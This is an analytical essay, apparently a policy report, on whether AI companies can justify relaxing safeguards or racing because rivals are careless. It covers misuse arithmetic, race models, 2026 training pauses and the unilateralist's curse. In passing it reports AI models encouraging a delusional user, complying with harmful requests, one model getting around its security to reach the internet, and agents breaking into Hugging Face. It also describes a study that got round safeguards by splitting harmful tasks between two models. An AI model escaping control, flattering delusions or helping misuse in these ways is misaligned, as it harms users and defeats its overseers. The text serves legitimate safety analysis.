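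If the developer relaxes its safeguards, the chance is 4 percent whatever *s* is. Relaxing them therefore adds 3(1 − *s*) percentage points. That is zero if the group is certain to find and use the rival's model, 0.3 if the group has a 90 percent chance of doing so, and 1.5 if it has a 50 percent chance. An increase of 0.3 points is a lot for a biological weapon.

Safeguards also do more than refuse requests. A developer that monitors its closed model may notice a customer who keeps asking about dangerous pathogens, and can ban him or tell the police. A misuser who tries the best-known model first may give himself away before he finds one with weaker safeguards. The developer loses that chance to catch him if it drops its monitoring because the rival has none.

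### What two models can do together

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested whether a misuser can do more with two models than with either one alone. They observed that many harmful tasks have a difficult part that is innocent in itself and an easy part that is plainly harmful. A capable, careful model will do the difficult part and a less capable, weakly guarded model will do the easy part, so the misuser never has to get past the careful model's safeguards.

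In their main experiment, the researchers tried to get models to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. They tested 300 cases, made up of 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 served as the capable models, and five open-weight models as the weaker ones. GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and contained the flaw. The researchers also had each model do both parts of the task alone, to check that any gain came from combining models rather than from dividing the work.

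They ran similar experiments on hacking scripts and nude images. The table gives some of the success rates. For each model used alone, it gives the rate for the better of the two single-model methods.

| Task and models | Weaker model alone | Capable model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code, Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Flawed code, Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
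| Hacking scripts, Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Nude images in unrealistic scenes, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3 | 2% | 0% | 30% |

The gain was smaller when the weaker model, such as Mistral 7B, could already do much of the work. Pairs of Claude models never scored above 4 percent on the flawed code, so the method needed a model that would do the harmful part.

In these experiments, one language model wrote the programming problems and another marked most of the answers, though security professionals would have been more reliable. The models were also far weaker than today's. Jones and colleagues still expected the gains to persist in realistic conditions because the differences were so large, and they found that success generally rose as either model improved. Later research supports the general finding, but not in every case. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation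 Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that dividing tasks worked better when combined with jailbreaks, though a model stripped of its refusals did better than either. *Magnet* (2026) found that spreading a harmful task over separate sessions worked on some models and failed on others.

Jones and colleagues concluded that even a well-behaved model could have a large marginal risk. A rival's weakly guarded model makes a careful developer's model more dangerous, however good the developer's safeguards are. Including the rival's model in the baseline does not remove this danger, because the developer's model adds the ability that the rival's lacks.

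The study is less direct evidence against relaxing safeguards because it paired a capable model with a much weaker one, whereas the safeguard argument assumes that the rival's model is about as capable as the developer's. A misuser who can also get the harmful part from the capable model is probably better off, as the good results of the model without refusals suggest. So refusals probably still matter, even though the misusers in the experiments got useful work out of models that refused them. Two equally capable models may also have different strengths, such as better chemistry in one and access to better tools in the other. Jones and colleagues thought such pairs might enable misuse too, but did not test them.

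### Accidents grow with the number of users

A person in mental distress confides in the assistant he already uses rather than searching for the one most likely to make him worse. If his assistant encourages his delusions, the harm to him is the same whether or not a rival sells a worse one.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated conversations in which models from both companies at first advised an apparently delusional user to seek help, then began to encourage him after he ignored the advice. This was especially common in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. These simulations don't show how often this happens with real users.

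Williams and colleagues also mention help with suicide attempts and bad health advice. Relaxing safeguards leaves the total risk of all these accidents unchanged only if it exposes no additional people, which is unlikely when each company has its own customers. Suppose a developer and its rival each have 10 million users, and that weak safeguards lead to 10 serious accidents a year per million users while strong ones lead to one.

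| Situation | Rival's accidents | Developer's accidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps strong safeguards | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Developer relaxes its safeguards | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Developer keeps strong safeguards, and 2 million users leave for the rival | 120 | 8 | 128 |

The last row accounts for customers who leave because they dislike a strict assistant. This weakens the case for strict safeguards a little, but the total would reach 200 only if all of the developer's customers moved to the rival.

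Some harms come from the way AI changes institutions and incentives, rather than from any single answer. Williams and colleagues call these structural risks and think they might also grow as companies deploy additional risky models. For example, if schools came to rely on assistants that give confident wrong answers, a second such assistant would spread the errors to more schools. These harms are harder to count than accidents, and Williams and colleagues offer no estimate.

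### Loss of control

In a loss-of-control event, the danger comes from the AI system itself, so it doesn't depend on anyone seeking out a dangerous model. Williams and colleagues think it even less likely for these events that a second risky model would leave total risk unchanged. In their example, two models that each have a 1 percent chance of causing such an event create a total risk of 1.99 percent if the risks are independent.

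Suppose the careful developer could keep its own model's risk down to 0.1 percent with good monitoring. Combined with the rival's 1 percent, total risk would be about 1.10 percent. If the developer relaxed its monitoring because the rival had little, and its own model's risk rose to 1 percent, total risk would rise by 0.89 percentage points, almost as much as the 0.9-point increase in the developer's own risk.

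If half of each model's risk came from a flaw they shared, the total would be lower, about 1.5 percent, but the second model would still add half a percentage point. A shared flaw is also a reason to keep monitoring, because whichever company notices it first can warn the other.

Williams and colleagues think escaped models might help each other, which could matter a great deal. If two models each had an independent 1 percent chance of escaping, both would escape in one case in 10,000. But if one escaped model had an even chance of freeing the other, both would be loose in about 1 percent of cases, a hundred times as often. The suggestion is speculative, but a model that never escapes can't take part in such cooperation.

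These differences can be hard to preserve in practice because one safeguard may serve several purposes. OpenAI's competitor clause limits any adjustment to the area in which the rival has been careless. But the same system may monitor for both customers planning cyberattacks and AI agents acting against instructions, so a developer that scales it back for one purpose weakens it for the other.

### Whether a developer can judge a rival's model

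Even for misuse, the developer must establish that its rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise total risk. Williams and colleagues point out that companies' frameworks don't explain how the companies would establish any of this. If a developer were 80 percent sure of each point, and its possible errors were independent, it would be only 51 percent sure of all three.

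Errors in comparing a company's risk with its rivals' are also likely to favour relaxing safeguards. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may be biased this way because they tend to think well of their own precautions, and competition gives them a motive to think badly of others'.

A model's safeguards are harder for outsiders to judge than its abilities. A tester can see that a model answers a question but may not see the company's account checks or what it did before release. Different methods can also protect equally well, so an unfamiliar safeguard isn't necessarily weak. Even the companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work.

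In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to assess each other by running their internal safety tests on each other's public models. They published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. This was an unusually good opportunity to assess a rival, because both companies cooperated and exchanged results before publication.

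Anthropic's researchers found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often went along with clearly harmful requests from simulated users, such as planning terrorist attacks, when their instructions encouraged it. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. The researchers also found that o4-mini cooperated with misuse more than Anthropic's own models did. But OpenAI (2025) reported that the Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini did. Both findings could be right, because Anthropic mainly tested willingness to help and OpenAI tested resistance to tricks. A developer that promises to stay "more protective" than its rival would have to decide which of these counts.

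The tests also left out much of what a competitor clause covers. Each company had relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the other could run its tests. Bowman and colleagues therefore warned that safeguards they had not tested might block much of the misuse in practice. A developer that overlooked this warning would have underestimated how careful its rival was.

Other limits could have made a rival's models look worse. Anthropic's researchers could not use tests that rely on a model's private reasoning, and they ran the OpenAI models in software built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6 percent of conversations. OpenAI said it was not aiming for exact comparisons, and Anthropic did not prioritize them. OpenAI also found that in one jailbreak test its automatic grader had made the Claude models look weaker than o3, when they were about equal.

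A developer also needs its rival's consent for an exercise like this. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reported that Anthropic withdrew the special access shortly afterwards, following a dispute over terms of use.

Government bodies have less reason to want a particular answer. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put the model significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the model's safeguards did not block offensive cyber work.

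Even this assessment could not show which model would help an attacker most. According to TechInformed, the institutes tested the American closed models with their safeguards off, although the public versions have them on. Kimi K3 was less able than those models, but an attacker could use all of its ability and only some of theirs. The institutes also ran fewer tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, which made the estimate of its ability less certain.

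### A model that nobody can recall

The safeguard argument is strongest when the rival's model is open-weight and as capable as the developer's. Nobody can recall such a model, so the developer doesn't have to predict that it will stay available, as it would with a closed model.

An open-weight release also makes misusers more likely to know about the model and be able to switch to it, because the press covers major open-weight models and many companies can host them. These models can also be cheap. Using advertised prices, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Real costs may differ.

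The remaining question is whether the open-weight model is as capable. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, each for a particular cyber skill, and on longer simulated attacks on whole networks. It concluded that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

The range partly reflects the kind of test. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on the short tasks, but only Opus 4.5, which was seven months older, on the long attacks. In June 2026 Anthropic could have cited the short tasks to argue that its safeguards on Opus 4.6 no longer prevented much. The results on the long attacks, which resemble real intrusions more closely, would have supported keeping those safeguards. However, AISI treated the long attacks as weaker evidence of the size of the gap because it had fewer of them.

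More recent evidence shows no sign that open-weight models have caught up. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. The index is a different measure, so this doesn't prove that the gap has widened since July. Closed models have meanwhile improved. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never done so.

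Safeguards are most useful during the lag before an open-weight model catches up. Suppose a developer sells a model for a year and an open-weight equal appears after six months. For the first six months, the developer's safeguards deny attackers something they can't get elsewhere, and defenders can use the time to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. After that, the safeguards prevent much less. A developer that relaxed them at release because an open-weight equal was coming would give up those six months of protection. The argument for relaxing safeguards is therefore stronger for a company's older models than for its newest one, where strict safeguards lose it the most business.

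AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests. An open-weight model that matches a closed one at breaking into networks might be better or much worse at biology, so a developer would need separate evidence before relaxing its biological filters.

On this evidence, the claim that one more weakly guarded model adds no risk holds best for cyberattacks by skilled groups once an equally capable open-weight model is available, because these groups follow new releases and can run them. The claim is weaker for novices who want a biological weapon. They may not find the open-weight model or manage to run it, and even a small increase in their chances of success could lead to many deaths. It is weakest for accidents and loss of control, where harm from the developer's model adds to harm from the rival's.

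Where the claim holds, it covers only the safeguards that the open-weight model has made redundant. Williams and colleagues suggest that a developer that weakened other safeguards too would expose itself to greater legal liability, because it had already recognised the danger they protect against. Many such decisions could also lower standards across the industry, a concern that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* raises.

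## Whether rivals would build the same thing anyway

The participation and pace arguments depend on rivals taking more care when a careful company joins them, and speeding up or taking less care when it stops. If rivals would build the same models at the same speed whatever the careful developer did, both arguments would fail, unless the first company to reach advanced AI decides the outcome for everyone.

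### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models how competing teams might respond to each other as they race to build the first very powerful AI. In the model, only the winner's AI matters.

Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. It chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When *μ* is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

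A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

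*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

With three teams, *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the safety level is 2/3, so the chance of disaster is one in three. A team that cut its safety by a further 0.03 would raise its chance of winning by 0.015. That gain is worth 0.01 to the team, but the added risk of disaster would lose it 0.03 × 1/3, which is also 0.01, so it has no reason to go lower.

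Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for two other cases, in which each team knows only its own capability or everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1:

| Teams | No one knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has to cut corners to have a chance of winning. When everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins, but it can keep only as much safety as its lead allows. With these values, a team that leads the next by 0.3 has a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster.

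Adding teams raises the danger throughout the table, but lowers it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Enmity also matters a great deal. Halving it to 0.5 in the three-team race lowers the three figures in the table to 0, 25 and 32 percent. To reduce it, Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing technology and merging teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on their model to study a promise by companies to share extremely large profits, so that each would lose less if a rival succeeded.

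The model's result weakens the participation argument. In most versions of the model, a new competitor gives every team a reason to cut its precautions, so a safer third company can't count on its rivals carrying on as before. But all the teams have the same motives, so the model doesn't show what happens when a newcomer would rather lose than take a risk. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* claims that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, a benefit the model leaves out.

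### Races with many rounds

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once. *To regulate or not* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) instead divide the race into many rounds. In each round, a team either takes precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. Teams earn money from products along the way. The more often the winner has skipped precautions, the more likely a disaster becomes.

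When a race has repeated rounds, a team can copy what its rival did in the last one. In a long race, a company gains little by becoming careless, because its rival soon does the same and both run a higher risk for the same share of the market. In a short race, one early lead may be enough to win. A careful company can therefore keep its rivals careful if the race is long and they can see what it does, which gives the participation argument some support.

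Experimental evidence suggests that people copy their rivals' safety choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players were significantly more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just chosen it. Their own previous choice made no clear difference by itself, and neither did raising the private risk of acting unsafely. The simplified game leaves out investors, regulators and other influences on a company. Still, the result counts against the idea that rivals' conduct is fixed, and it implies that unsafe choices can spread as easily as safe ones.

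### What newcomers bring to their rivals

A new frontier AI developer brings money into the industry. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's prospectus by Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi. Some of that money might have gone to OpenAI or Google if Anthropic didn't exist, but probably not all of it. David Hsu, a Wharton professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, said Anthropic wanted investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI, although the company admitted safety might not keep up.

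Newcomers also spread know-how, and there are some estimates of how much followers gain from the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind the American frontier and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow it. The estimate starts from computing power. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that Chinese developers recover half of that lead by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Followers also gain in other ways, such as waiting for expensive training data to become cheap.

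Anthropic's own models are among those that followers copy. ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba used 151 million exchanges with Claude to improve its models at software engineering and long tasks. In its February risk report, Anthropic listed this kind of copying as a way it might speed up other developers, but did not estimate the effect. Distillation speeds up Chinese developers by about six months, but Anthropic's contribution is smaller than that, because without Claude they would have copied other American models.

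Amodei claims that Anthropic also spreads good practice. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his description of a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses "market-like forces" to make others adopt them. Recruitment is his main example. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so.

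Safety frameworks are the best-documented case. About two years after Anthropic published its own, twelve other organisations had one. But governments also pushed for them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish such frameworks, so Anthropic's example doesn't fully explain their spread.

Exceptions seem to have spread too. Within about six months of Anthropic's broad competitor clause, five other companies had added comparisons with rivals to their policies. As with the frameworks, this timing doesn't prove copying. But a defender of the participation argument who credits Anthropic with the spread of the frameworks on this evidence should also credit it with the spread of the clauses. Anthropic itself doesn't count on others following its example. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that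 the wider industry might not adopt similar safety measures.

Mowshowitz replies to Amodei that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practice, and that even the best current practice is badly inadequate. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place. This is a serious problem for the participation argument, because recruits could still praise a company that was a few months behind. Amodei's mechanism gives a company a reason to be a prominent employer, but doesn't show that it needs the most capable model.

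### The pauses of 2026

A company gives up little by publishing a framework compared with stopping work. In 2026, companies did stop some of their work, which provides a rough test of how rivals respond when one company holds back.

In August, OpenAI paused for two weeks the training meant to prepare its latest models for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, Axios reported. The company had found that Astra might have Critical cyber ability, and its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the moment to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but pointed out that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same. The White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis,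 who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry-wide body to test them.

Anthropic wasn't slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. One analyst told Axios that this would most likely make Anthropic the first to reach AGI, meaning AI with broadly human abilities.

On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Ball (2026) recounts in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei had considered a 2023 open letter calling for a pause premature. He changed his mind because companies were now using AI to improve the next generation of AI, and because of the Hugging Face attack. Employees of frontier laboratories argued for pacing in an open letter of their own.

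Reactions to the proposed slowdown were mixed. Altman agreed almost at once that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and Elon Musk supported the idea, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. Trump was sceptical, as was Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI developers train on. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, since competition law might treat it as a cartel.

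Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that later in September, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after one of them got around its security and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus as promising to admit outside evaluators but treating the rest of pacing as something the whole industry would have to do. The prospectus also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the main training of a new model for more than a month. On 30 November, Amodei said the delay would be at least six weeks and could last longer if security and alignment weren't good enough by January.

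OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some work without a guarantee that the other would, which does not fit the prediction that rivals simply press on. This is weaker evidence that one company's restraint leads another to hold back, because OpenAI's pauses followed its own incidents and discoveries. Anthropic's delay is the better candidate, since no incident prompted it and it came after OpenAI had paused twice and Altman had endorsed the idea.

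### Whether anyone gained

The analyst's forecast about Anthropic has not come true so far. The company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months, which Mowshowitz considered slow by its standards. He thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI because customers disliked several of its models, worried about how long it kept their data, and found Astra impressive. OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November, Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't seem to have delayed it by more than a couple of months.

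Quarterly revenue is a poor measure of who is ahead in research, however, because it mostly reflects models trained earlier, and a two-week pause would hardly show up in it. An earlier delay had a more visible effect. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Its rivals presumably gained ground. But the pace argument also requires that the world became more dangerous as a result, and there is no sign in these accounts that other companies dropped precautions because Mythos was late.

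Amodei called Anthropic's six-week winter delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage posted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought his model understated this a little. These judgments are compatible because Anthropic keeps learning from small-scale research while its next product waits. It could lose customers while barely slowing progress towards dangerous AI.

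Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's measures. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping up this wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates this would delay full automation by about two months.

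Rivals can't respond to a pause they can't see. As Tech Trenches points out, no outsider saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic probably didn't invent the delay, because a false statement in the prospectus carries legal risk, but competitors can't use the prospectus to check what the company is doing now. If careful conduct spreads because companies copy each other, as in the many-round races, secrecy prevents much of the benefit.

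NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that OpenAI has begun to publish improvements in its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, despite the commercial sensitivity. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, this could increase the danger, because the figures give rivals some information about capability. OpenAI says it doesn't know its rivals' safety standards, which the model doesn't treat as uncertain. Perplexity figures might still help if the companies used them to set common thresholds, although OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories calculate them differently.

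### Chinese and open-weight developers

Amodei still opposes a full stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In the race model, this is high enmity, where a rival's success is nearly as bad as a disaster. American companies that would accept each other's success may not accept a Chinese company's, so restraint is easier to imagine among them than between the United States and China.

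Chinese developers' plans could change too, though, because they depend heavily on American progress. Suppose following American companies gives them six months of progress. If the American companies held back each new model for six more months, their Chinese competitors would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk therefore thinks release delays would probably preserve the American lead. It expects limits on computing power or on automated research to shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it.

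Whether rivals would build the same thing depends heavily on how well American companies can protect what they know. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences, which include hiding its models' full reasoning, have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Customers who use Claude for programming can still see the code it writes and the steps it takes, which are useful training material.

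The effect of a pause on the American lead depends mostly on its length. If every American company stopped completely, Chinese developers would catch up in about seven months at their present pace. ChinaTalk thinks the true lead is about two months longer, because American companies hold back their best models for a while. A six-week delay would therefore lose little of the lead, but a pause of several years would lose all of it unless China paused too. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would still pause AI research as soon as possible to signal seriousness to China, then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. He would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei relies less on an agreement. He supports three bills meant to hold China back, and argues that the American lead is large enough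 for reasonable precautions.

Good practice spreads to these developers in fewer ways. Amodei's recruiting method works among companies that compete for the same staff, so an engineer choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI has no effect on Moonshot AI in Beijing. Shanghai AI Lab did publish a safety framework, so there is some influence. But a framework does little to limit misuse of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, because they can remove its safeguards.

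Open-weight developers would therefore probably build the same thing anyway, but several months later if they had no American models to learn from. A careful company can reduce the danger from them by making its own models harder to copy, which doesn't require being first.

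## When every developer claims to be the safer one

The participation and pace arguments assume one careful company among careless ones. When they started, several frontier developers described themselves as roughly that careful company, and some of them regarded another frontier developer as the careless one.

### Careful founders

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would give the technology to the world through some kind of nonprofit and pay its staff as a startup would. The email appears in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, the newsletter Internal Tech Emails' collection of messages from public records.

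Altman's email contains the first premise of the participation argument, that others will build the technology regardless, but no evidence that Google was careless. Musk's objection to Google was mostly about power. Tom's Hardware quotes him as writing in 2016 that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, and that its co-founder Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Altman did plan a specific precaution. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity.

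According to Fortune (2023), Musk later fell out with OpenAI, which he had hoped would be a counterweight to Google. He launched xAI in July 2023 with the stated aim of understanding the true nature of the universe, and argued that a deeply curious AI would be good for humanity because people are interesting. Hagy (2023) noted that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity, and that each was therefore racing to build a superintelligent system that shared human interests.

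Anthropic's founders included members of the OpenAI team that trained GPT-3. In its 2023 essay on AI safety, Anthropic argued that some dangers might appear only in very large models, and that researchers can't study a model's inner workings properly unless their own organisation develops it. It concluded that safety research needed an institution that could build such models and put safety first. It admitted that its research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. As evidence of restraint, it said it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and didn't release it to the public until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

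Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. In its founding statement, the company promised to build only one product, a safe superintelligence, and said its business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. The founders planned to advance the technology as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

The two largest companies make a different case. Mark Zuckerberg argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that openly released models should be safer because many people can examine them. This claim is more about how models are released than about how careful Meta is. Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025) emphasises preparation and early risk assessment.

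OpenAI's founders cited Google, and people who had founded or worked at OpenAI then started three more companies. Each new company became part of the baseline that the others could cite. In 2015 Altman could point only to Google, but a company starting today can point to Google, OpenAI and the three later companies.

### Four companies, each 70 percent sure

Suppose there are four frontier developers, and the leaders of each are 70 percent sure that their company is the safest. Only one company can be the safest, ignoring ties, so a quarter of these claims are true. If the leaders' confidence were well founded, about 70 percent would be. Their average confidence therefore shouldn't exceed 25 percent.

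This doesn't show which company is overconfident. One of the four may have excellent evidence and be right to be 70 percent sure, in which case the other three companies' probabilities should add up to 30 percent. But all four will say they have excellent evidence.

A developer's sincere belief that it is the safest is weak evidence that it is. Suppose there are four companies, each with a 25 percent chance of being the safest before we know anything else about them. If the safest company's leaders would believe it was the safest 90 percent of the time, and any other company's leaders would believe the same of theirs 80 percent of the time, then learning that a company's leaders sincerely believe this raises its chance to only about 27 percent. Raising it from 25 to 70 percent would take evidence that is seven times as likely to exist if the company is the safest as if it isn't. A mission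 statement wouldn't provide that, but an inspection by outsiders with full access might.

More modest claims can be true of more companies. Two of the four can be in the safer half. Three can be safer than the average, if the fourth is unsafe enough, and three will be safer than the worst. A company that says it is "safer" without saying safer than whom may have good evidence for one of these claims but base its argument on another.

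### Why a company thinks well of itself

Motivated judgement is the tendency to find the evidence for a welcome conclusion more convincing than it is. A company that concludes it is the safest developer may keep building, raise money and feel good about it, while concluding that it is the second most careless would lead to a much less pleasant discussion.

Every developer can claim to be the safer one without lying. Leaders see their own precautions in detail, including the launches they delayed and argued over, but they learn about their rivals largely from product announcements and news of accidents. Staff who lose confidence in a company's safety tend to leave, so those who remain are more likely to think well of it. Some of those who leave start a competitor, and its staff will think well of its safety too.

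Matuschak, in his notes *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, found Anthropic's essay unpersuasive partly because it never discussed the incentives of the company's founders, funders or employees. He thought all of them would face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that a claim to resist that pressure needed a long justification. Anthropic did write "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development", but only about its expectation of rapid progress. The same bias could affect how careful it believes it is.

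A company can also change its view of what being careful requires. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models and wouldn't push the frontier. The company later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, and according to the post it never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. If that account is right, some people joined or funded Anthropic expecting it to be more cautious than it turned out to be.

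### The most optimistic company acts

Even without any bias, a group of well-meaning companies will tend to act more often than it should. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). They consider groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone, and each member acts if it thinks the step would be good overall. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

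Suppose that releasing a certain model's weights would do more harm than good, and that each company able to release them has a 20 percent chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. With one company, the chance of a harmful release is 20 percent. With four whose errors are independent, it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent, and with nine it is about 87 percent. The risk rises with the number of companies, even if each is equally careful, because it takes only one company's mistake to cause a harmful release.

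The company that acts will usually be the one with the most optimistic estimate of the risk, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. A company that is alone in thinking a step safe therefore has a reason to doubt its estimate. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that when any member of a group can act alone, the members pool what they know or defer to a group decision. A member that can't do either should be more reluctant to act alone than its own estimate suggests.

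This applies well to an open-weight release, because a single company can make one and nobody can undo it. It applies almost as well to the first model with a new dangerous ability. It applies poorly when a company is joining a frontier that others have already reached, because its own choice no longer decides whether the danger exists.

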